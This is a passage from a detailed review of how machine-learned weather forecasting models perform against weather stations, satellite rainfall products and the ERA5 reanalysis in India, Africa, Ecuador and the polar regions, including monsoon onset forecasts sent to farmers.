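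The result for flat land could reflect differences in observation density, since more measurements may come from low ground. But AIFS also has a coarser grid than the IFS, so it represents mountains less well. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues plan to sort the grid points by observation density, which could help separate the two explanations. Their comparison leaves out the tropics, and therefore most low-income countries.

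*Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compares AIFS and HRES forecasts worldwide, grouping grid points by income and population density. AIFS was better than HRES across most regions and groups, but on average it worked best in densely populated, high-income areas. The study used ERA5 as the reference, so regional differences in the errors that the forecasts share with ERA5 could explain some of this pattern.

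Poorer countries therefore seem to have gained from the switch to learned models, though perhaps less than richer ones. Station measurements are a more direct test.

### Learned models against Indian stations and rain gauges

Gupta and colleagues tested seven learned models over India: FourCastNet, FourCastNet-SFNO, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and GenCast. They compared temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 with measurements from 458 weather stations, using the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error. Errors against the stations were 15–45% larger than errors against the ERA5 reanalysis.

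The models also tended to score best against the data they were trained on, as would be expected if they shared that data's errors. Most had their lowest errors against ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on a wide mix of datasets, had its lowest errors against HRES. GraphCast did best against ERA5 up to one day ahead and against HRES after that, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its additional training on HRES data.

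No model was best for every variable when scored against the weather stations. AIFS and Aurora were most accurate for temperature, FourCastNet and GraphCast for east–west wind, and AIFS for north–south wind. FourCastNet's result is surprising because the model is unstable at long range. Gupta and colleagues judge AIFS the most accurate and usable overall.

Over the monsoon season, one-day rainfall forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast closely matched but slightly exceeded the national rainfall in a gridded dataset that draws on up to 6,995 gauges. The excess may be due to the gauges, which catch too little rain because of wind and splashing.

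The models also produced too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain, especially on days with more than 50 mm. They probably underestimate heavy rain by more than the comparison shows, because gauges can catch too little rain and turning their readings into a grid tends to flatten local peaks.

GraphCast had the lowest average error for one-day forecasts in all four regions tested in 2024, but it underestimated extreme rain the most. AIFS came closest to the observed frequency of heavy rain. AIFS also had a lower average error than GraphCast at longer lead times in 2024, but GraphCast had the lower error at most lead times in 2022, so two seasons are not enough to rank them. GenCast's three-day forecasts missed most of the rainfall peaks in the southern state of Kerala.

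Rainfall forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS correlated more strongly with ERA5's rainfall than with the gauge measurements. ERA5 doesn't use those gauges, so the two models have probably learned some of the errors in its physics-based rainfall.

During the May 2022 heatwave in Delhi, AIFS forecasts fell 5°C short of the observed maximum temperature, but this error has a simpler cause. AIFS gives values every six hours, and its daytime values for India are at 11:30 and 17:30 local time. The hottest part of the afternoon falls between them, so even a forecast that was perfect at both times would miss the peak.

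### Stations in Africa and Ecuador

Ligawa, Kaburia and wa Maina, from a university in Nyeri, Kenya, ran GraphCast over Africa and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosted the work, reports that the rainfall and temperature errors were about twice those typical of Europe.

The African half of that comparison is a direct test against station measurements. Ligawa and Kaburia, in *Weather Monitoring*, describe a forecasting system that combines ERA5 with data from TAHMO, a network of nearly 800 stations across the continent, so the stations in this test probably belong to it. The European half is much weaker, because Russo gives only typical errors for Europe and describes no matching run there with the same season, score and kind of station.

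The factor of two is hard to interpret without a matched test. A wetter climate tends to produce larger rainfall errors even if the forecasts are equally skilful. Differences in instruments and terrain could also contribute. For temperature, a true factor of two in raw error would mean an even wider gap in skill, at least in tropical Africa, because temperatures there vary less from day to day than in Europe.

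Wa Maina attributes the errors to training on ERA5, which does not always capture local African weather, and proposes further training on regional data. That is plausible, but Russo does not mention how a physics-based model such as the IFS performed at the same stations. If the IFS did equally badly there, the cause could be poor starting analyses or unpredictable weather rather than the training data.

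*Evaluating rainfall forecasts in Ecuador* (Iza Wong, 2025) tested learned and physics-based models at the same weather stations. It compared the IFS, several versions of AIFS, GraphCast and the high-resolution physics-based model of the EU's Destination Earth programme. Ecuador has a coast, high mountains and part of the Amazon basin, and many of its rainfall records are incomplete. Of 821 stations with records since 1980, only 216 had at least half of their data and passed the quality checks. The forecast comparison used 30 stations and covered 2023 and 2024.

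AIFS had the smallest bias and the best overall scores, including the equitable threat score, which is the share of forecast or observed events that a model got right, after allowing for lucky hits. GraphCast had the lowest equitable threat score on the coast. The physics-based models predicted too much rain in total but better captured the location and intensity of extreme rain. Iza Wong attributes this to their finer grids and physical basis.

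All the models performed poorly on extreme rain, but the sample is small. In two ordinary years, 30 stations would together record about 220 days above the 99th percentile, many of them from the same storms.

Among the versions of AIFS, experimental ones trained on two satellite-based rainfall datasets, IMERG and MSWEP, did especially well. ERA5, by contrast, overestimated heavy rain on the coast in Iza Wong's tests. This suggests that the rainfall data used in training can limit how well a learned model performs, and that better data can improve its performance even in a country with few reliable gauges.

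### How much of the gap is already in ERA5

Even a forecast that matched ERA5 exactly would score worse against weather stations than against ERA5, because ERA5 differs from the stations. RealBench, by Li and colleagues, tested eight learned models on 2025 weather, using ERA5, ECMWF's operational analysis and 11,539 weather stations as references. It also compared ERA5 with the stations directly and found an average temperature RMSE of 2.14°C, which can be used to estimate this effect.

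The table adds the square of that mismatch to the squared error of AIFS. This assumes that the mismatch and the error are unrelated, and that the operational analysis differs from the stations by as much as ERA5 does.

| Lead time | RMSE against the operational analysis | Expected RMSE at stations | Actual RMSE at stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90°C | 2.32°C | 2.28°C |
| 3 days | 1.07°C | 2.39°C | 2.42°C |
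| 5 days | 1.41°C | 2.56°C | 2.72°C |
| 7 days | 1.89°C | 2.86°C | 3.25°C |
| 10 days | 2.58°C | 3.35°C | 4.16°C |

For the first three days, the mismatch accounts for almost the entire gap. At one day it makes up nearly nine tenths of the squared error at the stations, so a one-day station score is a poor measure of the forecast model. The later excess probably arises because the global score mostly covers ocean, where air temperature changes slowly, while most stations are on land in regions with more variable weather.

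The 2.14°C combines representativeness error, which is not a forecast error, with error in ERA5, which a learned model may have learned to reproduce. This calculation cannot separate the two. A well-observed plain and an unobserved mountain valley could have the same total for different reasons.

A similar calculation shows that the mismatch between ERA5 and the stations could account for the 15–45% gap in India. If the temperature RMSE against ERA5 is 1.5°C, and the percentages apply to RMSE as well as to mean absolute error, a mismatch of 0.9–1.6°C would be enough to produce the gap. The global average mismatch is larger than that.

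But in India the gap between errors against stations and errors against ERA5 widens with lead time, which a fixed mismatch between the stations and ERA5 cannot explain. At 15 days, Gupta and colleagues found errors against the stations about twice those against ERA5. If the RMSE against ERA5 were 2.5°C by then, the mismatch would have to be 4.3°C. In RealBench, the ratio for AIFS falls from 2.5 at one day to 1.6 at ten days, as expected with a fixed mismatch. Gupta and colleagues do not explain why the ratio grows in India, and this growth is more concerning than the 15–45% figure itself.

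Scoring a physics-based model at the same stations would greatly help separate forecast error from representativeness error. If representativeness error is unrelated to either model's error, it adds the same amount to both mean squared errors and cancels when they are subtracted. Suppose a learned model has an RMSE of 2.5°C at the stations and the IFS has 2.7°C. Their mean squared errors differ by about 1.0°C², and this difference comes from the forecasts, however large the representativeness error is. The cancellation is only approximate, because a model with a finer grid has less representativeness error.

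The text of the Indian study gives no such score, and RealBench has no physics-based model for comparison, so neither can show whether learned models' scores drop more than those of physics-based models when stations replace ERA5 as the reference. Iza Wong's results come closest to answering this, and the answer depends on whether the test is ordinary or extreme rain.

### What a global station average leaves out

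Adding more stations reduces random error but does not make the average representative. In RealBench, the United States contributes the most stations. Coverage is dense in North America, Europe and parts of Asia, and sparse over deserts, high latitudes, and parts of Africa and South America. Brazil and India are among the larger contributors, so the average does not reflect only rich countries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the average is more reliable for densely observed regions.

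A regional failure can be even harder to see in a station average than in an area average. Africa covers about 6% of the Earth's surface. If a model's RMSE doubled there, and errors had previously been the same everywhere, the area-weighted global RMSE would rise by about 9%. A network of 115 stations, about the size of the one in the Kenyan study, would make up only 1% of RealBench's stations. If those were the only African stations and each station counted equally, the same doubling would raise the global RMSE by 1.5%, from 2.28°C to about 2.31°C.

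RealBench's quality control also puts some ERA5 values back into the reference data. Li and colleagues divide each station temperature in degrees Celsius by ERA5's value for the same place, and if the ratio is above 6, they replace the measurement with ERA5's value. This check is erratic because the ratio depends on how close the temperatures are to 0°C. A reading of −13°C where ERA5 has −2°C gives a ratio of 6.5 and is replaced, but a reading of −31°C where ERA5 has −20°C passes, although the difference is also 11°C. The first reading could come from a faulty thermometer, or from a cold night that ERA5 missed, which is the kind of error a station test should reveal.

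Averaging station scores within each country, and then across countries, would stop the largest networks from dominating. SAFE's categories could be used for this, and would also allow separate station scores by income. But a country with two or three stations would have a very uncertain score, and a country with no reporting stations would have no score. Tests against reanalysis include such countries, although reanalysis is less reliable there.

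## Rainfall forecasts in Africa and India

Satellite rainfall products cover places without weather stations, so researchers can use them to test learned models across all of Africa. But the products have their own errors, and over dry land, which model looks best can depend on the product used.

### Why rain is hard to forecast and to score

Much tropical rain falls from storms far smaller than a model grid cell. GraphCast and several other learned models use cells about 25 km across. A storm 5 km across covers about 3% of such a cell, so if it drops 50 mm of rain, the cell average is 1.6 mm. The IFS now has a 9 km grid, which is still too coarse to simulate individual storms.

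The training data are also weak, because ERA5's rainfall comes largely from its physics-based model. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that ERA5 is too dry in north-west India and too wet in the south-east around June.

Rainfall is also hard to handle statistically, because many days have none and a few have a great deal. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) point out that Pangu-Weather's developers did not investigate rainfall, in *Physics-Based vs Data-Driven 24-Hour Probabilistic Forecasts of Precipitation for Northern Tropical Africa*. GraphCast forecasts rainfall, but its developers left it outside the scope of their work.

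Physics-based models also struggle to forecast African rain. In *Challenges and ways forward for sustainable weather and climate services in Africa*, Lamptey, Sahabi Abed and colleagues (2024) attribute this to unpredictable storms, missing observations, and the fact that most global models were developed in and for the mid-latitudes. The observation gap remains even though funders have spent many millions on weather radars for African countries. Very few of these radars deliver useful data.

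In West and central equatorial Africa, even statistically corrected physics-based forecasts improve little on climatology (the range of past rainfall for the time of year). Beating the IFS there is therefore only weak evidence that a learned model forecasts rainfall well.

### Four models and three references

The Kenyan test of GraphCast had no physics-based model for comparison. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a test across Africa, using satellite products instead of stations. It compares GraphCast, GenCast and a newer Google DeepMind model, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), with ECMWF's 50-member IFS ensemble. FGN produces its ensemble by randomly varying the parameters of its neural network. The forecasts date from 2020 to 2025, with some years missing for the IFS and FGN, and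 extend one to nine days ahead.

All three references blend satellite data with gauges, but in different ways:

| Product | Producer | Satellite data | Gauge data | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG (final version) | US and Japanese space agencies | Microwave and infrared | Monthly gauge analysis, used to adjust the totals | 0.1° |
| RFEv2 | US weather agency NOAA | Microwave and infrared | Station reports exchanged internationally | 0.1° |
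| CHIRPS | University of California, Santa Barbara | Infrared, used to measure how long cold cloud persists | Stations, combined with a map of long-term average rainfall | 0.05° |

None of these products is a reanalysis, which removes the most direct way for a model trained on ERA5 to share errors with the data used to evaluate it. But all three use infrared images and rain gauges, so their errors may be related to one another. The gauges also correct the satellite estimates least where gauges are sparsest.

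### Recalibration and the potential CRPS

A raw rainfall score reflects both how well a model distinguishes wetter days from drier ones and how closely its amounts match local rainfall. A weather service with past data can often correct the amounts, so Nath and colleagues recalibrate every forecast before scoring it. They use isotonic distributional regression, which turns each forecast into a probability distribution.

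The method recalibrates a forecast using the amounts of rain that followed similar forecasts in the past. Its one constraint is that a higher forecast can never mean a lower chance of exceeding a given amount of rain. Suppose forecasts of 10 mm were followed by 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12 mm. The next time the model forecasts 10 mm, the recalibrated forecast gives each of those five outcomes a 20% chance. If 2 mm then falls, the original forecast has a CRPS of 8 mm and the recalibrated one has a CRPS of 1.2 mm.

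The potential CRPS is the score after recalibration. It depends on how a model's forecasts rank from lowest to highest, not on their size, so a model that always predicts twice the right amount of rain gets the same potential CRPS as one that predicts the right amount.

Nath and colleagues fit the regression separately for each model, lead time, reference and climate zone, and test it on pairs of years left out of the fit. For the ensembles, they recalibrate the average of the members, which worked better than using the full ensemble. Because they had few years of data, they pool all the grid cells in a climate zone. A bias that affects one valley but not the rest of its zone can therefore survive recalibration. They expect pooling to work least well where the climate changes sharply over short distances, as in the Ethiopian Highlands and the Rift Valley.

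### Where learned models beat the IFS

In wet areas, where rainfall averaged at least 1 mm a day for the month, all three learned models beat the IFS when scored against each of the three references. Their potential CRPS was better by about 0.007 mm per hour against IMERG and by about half that against RFEv2 and CHIRPS. The IFS's advantage over climatology was also about half as large against those two products, so the products may limit how much skill any model can show.

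For GraphCast and FGN, the median gain over the IFS was about 5% in most seasons and at most lead times. This median includes only grid cells where the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level, so the typical gain across all cells is probably smaller. Against IMERG, more than half of the cells passed this test for FGN in most cases. Against CHIRPS, only about a quarter passed up to five days ahead, and fewer after that. About 10% would pass by chance if the models were equally good everywhere.

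The gains against IMERG in 2024 and 2025 varied by region:

| Region and season | Change in potential CRPS relative to the IFS |
|---|---|
| Eastern and southern Africa, October to May | 7–10% better |
| Around Cameroon and Gabon, June to September | More than 15% better at one day, falling to 2–5% |
| Congo Basin, all seasons | 3–5% better at all lead times |
| Sahel, October to May | Slightly worse in places, mostly not significant |
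| Ethiopian Highlands, June to September | Slightly worse in places, mostly not significant |

The Congo Basin has the smallest gains, but also the steadiest. Nath and colleagues suggest that sparse observations lead to inaccurate starting conditions, which may limit how much a better model can help. The small gains could also come from errors in IMERG, the reference data, because few gauges are available to correct it in the Congo Basin and random error in a reference makes models look more alike. Experiments that add observations over Africa test the first explanation more directly.

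June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, was the hardest season to forecast. The IFS lost its advantage over climatology at lead times of five to seven days. The learned models lost theirs at about seven days when scored against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, but kept some skill when scored against IMERG.

The learned models' advantage also shrank with elevation. In wet areas above 2,000 m, the models did not differ meaningfully when measured against IMERG, and the IFS was slightly better when measured against RFEv2 at lead times under seven days. These results are uncertain because few wet grid cells lie that high. In dry areas above 2,000 m, the IFS did better against both RFEv2 and CHIRPS, probably because its finer grid represents mountains more accurately.

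Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funded this study of three Google DeepMind models, though the paper states that the funder had no role in the design or interpretation. One of the paper's authors works at ECMWF, which develops the IFS. Some of the earlier test years overlap with the data used to fine-tune the learned models, but the regional comparison largely avoids this problem by using only 2024 and 2025.

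### How CHIRPS changes the result

When Nath and colleagues averaged over the whole continent, the same forecasts gave three different results:

| Reference | All areas | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | Learned models beat the IFS | Learned models beat the IFS | Negligible differences between models |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | Learned models beat the IFS | Negligible differences between models |
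| CHIRPS | All models except GraphCast are worse than climatology | Learned models beat the IFS | All models are worse than climatology |

Most of the disagreement comes from the dry areas. Measured against CHIRPS, GraphCast was only about 0.001 mm per hour worse than climatology there, while the other models were 0.015–0.02 mm per hour worse. Of the three products, only CHIRPS suggests that GraphCast is by far the best model for dry regions.

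Nath and colleagues suspect that an artefact in CHIRPS favours GraphCast. CHIRPS applies its correction by multiplication, so wherever the long-term average is zero, the estimate stays at zero even when satellites detect rain. GraphCast makes a single forecast and can predict no rain at all, whereas an ensemble's average is above zero if any member predicts rain. GraphCast may therefore match the artificial zeros better without forecasting the weather any better.

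The same zeros could explain why every model did worse than climatology. If CHIRPS never shows rain in a grid cell, that cell's climatology gets a perfect CRPS of zero. A forecast with a 5% chance of 10 mm scores 0.025 mm, which is worse. Recalibration might not fix this, because it pools these cells with rainier ones in the same climate zone.

Model errors may also partly explain the poor scores in dry areas. Physics-based and learned models both tend to produce too much very light rain, which would worsen their scores there whatever reference data they were compared with. Nath and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would require station data from these areas.

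### What recalibration can and cannot fix

The potential CRPS measures how good a forecast could be after a weather service corrected it with local data. A user without such data gets the raw forecast, including errors that the score leaves out. For example, GraphCast underestimated heavy rain compared with Indian gauges. If it did so consistently, recalibration would remove much of that error from the score, but the raw forecast a farmer reads would still predict too little rain.

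Weather services without rain gauges can recalibrate forecasts against satellite rainfall estimates. But errors in those estimates then become part of the target, much as ERA5's errors do when a learned model trains on ERA5. IMERG, one such satellite product, is less reliable over complex terrain and along coasts.

Recalibration gives probability only to rainfall amounts that occurred in its own training data, so it cannot forecast a record amount. Nath and colleagues expect the learned models' gains to hold for heavier rain but did not test this separately. Recalibration also treats each grid cell separately, but flood forecasters need to know whether heavy rain will fall across a whole river basin at once.

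A service may also have to repeat the correction as forecasting systems change. Nath and colleagues cite an ECMWF finding that fine-tuned learned models are especially sensitive to upgrades of the IFS. An upgrade changes the analysis the models start from, so their forecasts can get worse even though the models have not changed.

Rather than correct a global model, Walz and colleagues trained a neural network on gridded rainfall data to forecast the next day's total over northern tropical Africa. They then used isotonic regression to turn its forecasts into probabilities. In tests on 2011–2019, the network clearly beat climatology and ECMWF's ensemble, both raw and statistically corrected. Combining it with physics-based forecasts improved the results slightly further.

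One likely reason for this success is that rain in West Africa often moves in coherent patterns linked to tropical waves, so recent rain in one place helps predict rain in another. But the forecasts were scored against IMERG, which favours a network trained on the same kind of data. Comparing the network with corrected ECMWF forecasts reduces this advantage but may not remove it. The result also applies only to forecasts one day ahead.

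### Forecasting the start of the Indian monsoon

India's rainfall records go back to 1901, so researchers can test learned models against long series of gauge measurements. Masiwal and colleagues did this for the start of the monsoon, which affects when farmers sow. They compared six learned models (AIFS, FuXi, FuXi-S2S, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM) with the IFS, using gridded data from 1,380 rainfall stations.

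Monsoon onset here means the start of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell at that location. The monsoon usually reaches Kerala, in the far south, around 2 June, and excluding earlier rain removes about 74% of false starts. The forecasts start twice a week from early May, whether or not rain is coming, so the test also counts false alarms.

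For 2019–2024, the researchers focused on the core monsoon zone, mostly in central India. Up to 15 days ahead, most models' forecasts of the monsoon's onset date were about two days more accurate than the long-term average date. At 16–30 days, most were no better than the average date, although the IFS and GenCast kept some skill to about three weeks. No model was consistently best. The sample is small, with one onset a year in each of about ten grid cells, so the researchers also tested most of the learned models on 1965–1978. Those years predate most of the models' training data, but the forecasts' starting conditions are less accurate because there were few satellite observations.

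The models did better when the researchers defined onset by large-scale winds, and most beat the average onset date even 16–30 days ahead. Masiwal and colleagues suggest that these winds are easier to predict than local rain. They also note that the wind forecasts were judged against ERA5, which supplied the training data for most of the models.

In 2025 the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, but its northward advance then stalled for more than two weeks. AIFS and NeuralGCM both predicted the pause in forecasts made on 20 May. Their scores for the season depended strongly on lead time:

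| Measure and lead time | Average date | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days | 6.0 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16–30 days | 6.0 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False alarm rate, 16–30 days | 28.6% | 34.0% | 29.9% |

Because one large-scale pause affected much of central India, the ten grid cells are closer to a single test than to ten separate ones.

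### A baseline that reflects what farmers know

The average onset date is a weak baseline late in the season, because a farmer who has seen no steady rain by the end of June knows that the monsoon is late. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) update the odds of onset as the season goes on. In one region near 18°N, onset falls in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. If onset has not happened by 26 June, the chance for that week rises to 42%, because only about a fifth of years have a later onset.

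This baseline uses no weather forecast, yet it beat NeuralGCM's raw probabilities. At longer lead times, it also beat the recalibrated probabilities on some measures. Aitken and colleagues argue that farmers should receive a forecast only if it improves on what they already know. Beyond one week, the learned models did not meet that standard on their own.

The researchers therefore combined the baseline with rainfall forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM, using a regression that weights each source differently at each lead time. They graded the result with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if onset came that week, 0 if not). For 2000–2024, the blend was about 15% better than the updated baseline one week ahead. The gain shrank at longer lead times but remained positive out to four weeks. Many of those years overlap with the learned models'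 training data, which could inflate the scores.

Using fewer years of gauge data for the baseline barely harmed the blend. Aitken and colleagues think this suggests the method could work in regions with less data, such as East Africa. However, their experiment shortened India's rainfall record without removing any gauges. A sparse network would also make the rainfall data used to fit and score the blend less accurate.

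### Forecasts for farmers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted the blended forecasts weekly to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The blend's Brier score that year was about 20% better than fixed climatology's, compared with 5–10% better in 2000–2024. The forecasts were only about as accurate as in a typical year, but the margin was larger because the pause made climatology perform badly.

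The 2025 score also leaves out messages that came too late. In seven of the 28 grid cells that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message, and in another five a message went out one to three days after the rains started. Aitken and colleagues exclude these forecasts because the model did not cause the delay, but they would still have been useless to a farmer deciding when to sow. The team chose the areas partly because the models performed well there, so the results may not apply to the rest of India.

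Precision Development, which helped deliver the messages, says the forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause. In the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, Michael Kremer, an economist and co-author of both monsoon studies, estimates that such programmes likely generate more than $100 for farmers per dollar of government spending. His estimate does not measure forecast accuracy.

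Farmers act on monsoon forecasts. In a trial reported in Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), farmers who had expected a shorter season than the one forecast increased their spending before harvest by 34%. Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions measure a forecast's value better than one season's harvest does. For instance, a cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed even if it yields less in a good year.

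That argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast and that its probabilities are reliable. Farmers may change their plans because of a confident forecast that turns out to be wrong. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the crop scientist Arun Shanker warns that a false early onset can kill seedlings and force farmers to pay to sow again.

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department launched onset forecasts for individual blocks, which are subdivisions of a district. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that the system covers 3,196 blocks and issues forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead. It combines physics-based models with AI. The minister who launched it gave an error margin of around four days, according to Rediff (2026). This figure is hard to judge without a lead time, since AIFS's average error in 2025 was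 2.3 days at the shorter range and 6.8 days at the longer one. The earlier scores don't establish how accurate the block forecasts are either, because they are for grid cells 2° or 4° across, much larger than a block.

The department also issues a separate forecast for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala. In 2026 it predicted 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) reports that the monsoon arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin ended. That error is not evidence against the block-level system. To test the new system, researchers would need to compare its archived weekly probabilities with gauge measurements from the same blocks, including those where the rain arrived before the first forecast.

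## Forecasts for the Arctic and Antarctic

Over Arctic sea ice in winter, ERA5's near-surface air temperature is about 4°C too high. A learned model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have the same error, and a test against ERA5 would not show it. The evidence that ERA5 is wrong near the poles is much stronger than the evidence on how much learned models reproduce its errors.

### Why ERA5 is too warm over sea ice

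In winter the water under the ice is close to −2°C, while the air above it can be colder than −30°C, so heat flows up through the ice. Snow on top slows this flow, and 20 cm of it insulates about as well as 1.5 m of ice. The physics-based model behind ERA5 has no snow layer on sea ice, so too much heat reaches the surface and warms the air. There are few thermometers on the ice to correct the error.

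*Machine Learning Eliminates Reanalysis Warm Bias and Reveals Weaker Winter Surface Cooling* (Hossain, Keil et al., 2026) estimates the warm bias in the ERA5 reanalysis using measurements from five Arctic expeditions. Only two of these, SHEBA in 1997–98 and MOSAiC in 2019–20, drifted with the ice for a full year. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the expeditions' measurements from 16 ERA5 variables, then used the networks to correct ERA5 across the ice-covered Arctic for 1994–2024. The original and corrected temperatures differ by an average of 4°C from November to March and about 1.5°C in summer.

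Hossain and colleagues held out one whole expedition at a time, training on the others and testing on the one held out. Testing on randomly chosen hours would have been too easy, because measurements from neighbouring hours of one expedition are very similar. The corrected data were more accurate than ERA5 in every case. For N-ICE2015, which drifted north of Svalbard in the first half of 2015, the temperature RMSE fell by about 34%, from 3.8°C to 2.5°C. A winter bias of about 1.3°C remained, so "eliminates" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement.

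A 34% cut in RMSE is a 56% cut in squared error. The network used only ERA5's own variables, so more than half of ERA5's squared error at N-ICE2015 was predictable from them. A learned weather model should copy predictable error. The comparison is inexact, because a forecasting model uses different variables and its inputs describe the atmosphere six hours earlier, but it suggests that much of this error is learnable.

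ERA5 also misrepresents winter cloud over the ice. In the expeditions' measurements, the surface tends to be in one of two states. Under clear skies it loses about 45 watts per square metre through infrared radiation, and under cloud it loses about 5. In ERA5, the most common loss is around 20. A model trained on ERA5 would learn that this in-between state is normal for the Arctic winter.

ERA5's ice surface is too warm, so it radiates too much heat. Its winter heat loss is about twice that in the corrected data. That loss implies 150–200 cm of ice growth from October to March, compared with 80–120 cm in both the corrected data and satellite estimates. The satellite estimates are a useful check because the networks never trained on ice thickness, but the comparison is inexact because real ice also thickens when floes pile up.

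### ERA5 over Greenland and Antarctica

ERA5 is too warm over high parts of the Greenland ice sheet as well. *Spatiotemporal variability of air temperature biases in regional climate models* compares ERA5 with measurements from 35 locations over 1995–2020. The average bias was 0.4°C at sites below 1,500 m and more than 1.7°C at higher sites.

Garza-Girón (2024) compared ERA5 temperatures with measurements from 17 automatic stations in the McMurdo Dry Valleys of Antarctica. The biases changed with the season and had no clear relationship with elevation, so a fixed elevation correction would not remove them.

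ERA5's wind timing can be good even where its wind speeds are wrong. Caton Harrison, Biri and colleagues compared three reanalyses with summer satellite measurements of the easterly winds that circle the Antarctic coast. ERA5 had the highest correlation, 0.91, but its speeds were biased near steep terrain and in strong winds. Correlation ignores constant offsets and differences in scale, so winds that were always 30% too weak would still correlate perfectly with the measurements.

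### Learned models at Antarctic stations

*GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations* (Guk, 2026) tests whether a learned model shares such errors. It extends Rakoczy, Bromwich and Wang's (2026) evaluation of ERA5's Antarctic winds. The study compares monthly average wind speeds from GraphCast's one-day forecasts, ERA5 and station measurements. The comparison covers four low-lying stations for 2018–2020, after GraphCast's main training period.

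GraphCast stayed close to ERA5 at all four stations, while ERA5 differed substantially from the measurements. We would expect this pattern if GraphCast has learned ERA5's errors. Monthly averages are useful for testing this because random daily errors largely cancel out, leaving the persistent ones.

At three of the four stations, GraphCast was further from the measurements than ERA5, and Guk suggests that GraphCast may amplify ERA5's errors. The evidence is weak, because if GraphCast were equally likely to be better or worse than ERA5 at each station, it would be worse at three or more about 31% of the time. ERA5 also has an advantage, because it uses observations from the day in question while GraphCast forecasts a day ahead.

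The results are preliminary, and Guk says that four stations are too few for strong conclusions. Cold air draining off the ice sheet produces strong winds in valleys narrower than a grid cell, so part of the gap between ERA5 and the stations is probably representativeness error. A physics-based model on a similar grid might have missed the same winds, but there is no such forecast for comparison.

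Rakoczy, Dey Shuvo and colleagues describe a wider test in a conference abstract in *The 21st Workshop on Antarctic Meteorology and Climate* (Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic, 2026). They obtained Aurora, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet forecasts from two US research centres and compared them with station observations south of 50°S. The forecasts started twice a day in December 2025 and January 2026 and ran for up to ten days. In preliminary results, all four models were generally skilful for surface pressure and temperature, with errors of similar size.

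The four models also made mistakes in the same places. All of them underestimated coastal winds and had larger temperature errors near the northern Antarctic Peninsula. This could be because all four trained heavily on ERA5, or because their grids are similarly coarse and both regions have steep terrain. Forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis were generally better than those started from the US weather agency's, so some of the error came from the starting state rather than the learned models.

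The test covers only the Antarctic summer. Snow also builds up around the station masts, leaving the anemometers closer to the surface until technicians visit to raise them. An anemometer too close to the snow will usually record wind speeds that are too low, which would hide part of a model's underestimate.

### The Arctic Ocean in spring and Europe in winter

Björndal's *A comparison between Numerical Weather Prediction and Machine Learning-based forecasts* is a student poster on the website of the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute. It compares the IFS with four learned models (AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet) over the Arctic Ocean between 80°N and 88°N. The comparison covers seven weeks that coincided with the ARTofMELT expedition in spring 2023.

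The IFS had a lower average RMSE against the analysis than the learned models for the first three days, and the learned models did better after that. AIFS and GraphCast were the best of the learned models. If the reference was ECMWF's own analysis, the early lead of the IFS may be partly due to error it shares with that analysis, which lasts longest where observations are scarce.

The expedition's wind measurements are a more independent reference, but they cover one small area. None of the models predicted a storm on 26 May three days ahead, and some predicted strong winds around 20 May that did not occur. Björndal notes that the IFS has known temperature errors in the Arctic, which could pass to the learned models through ERA5. The poster covers only late April to mid-June, so it cannot show whether this happens in winter, when ERA5's warm bias is largest.

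Learning from ERA5 seems to have improved winter temperature forecasts in central Europe. *Verifying 2 m temperature forecasts in wintertime anticyclonic conditions* (Karmouche, Pyrina and colleagues, 2025) compared AIFS with the IFS in the winter of 2024–25. High pressure often traps a thin layer of low cloud over central Europe. The IFS forecast too little of this cloud, so it let too much sunlight reach the ground and its daytime temperatures were too high. On 31 December, its short-range forecasts for southern Germany were 2–5°C too warm, while those from AIFS were within 2°C of the observations.

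Karmouche and colleagues attribute the difference partly to training. Dense station measurements keep ERA5's surface temperatures over Europe close to reality, and AIFS learned from those corrected temperatures. The IFS also starts from a corrected analysis, but its forecast temperatures then depend on how it represents cloud and mixing. The explanation is tentative because they have not yet established whether better cloud forecasts caused the better temperatures.

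If this explanation is right, the same training method should have the opposite effect over Arctic sea ice, where few measurements correct the physics-based model's error. A learned model would learn that error instead of the correction. Researchers could test this by running GraphCast for the winter of 2019–20, which is after its main training period, and comparing its forecast temperatures with MOSAiC's measurements on the ice.

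### Wind in northern Norway

Northern Norway has Arctic weather and difficult terrain, but far more weather stations than the polar ice. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, a recent model from Nvidia. It used wind measurements from 12 stations for 2016–2022 and forecasts up to three days ahead.

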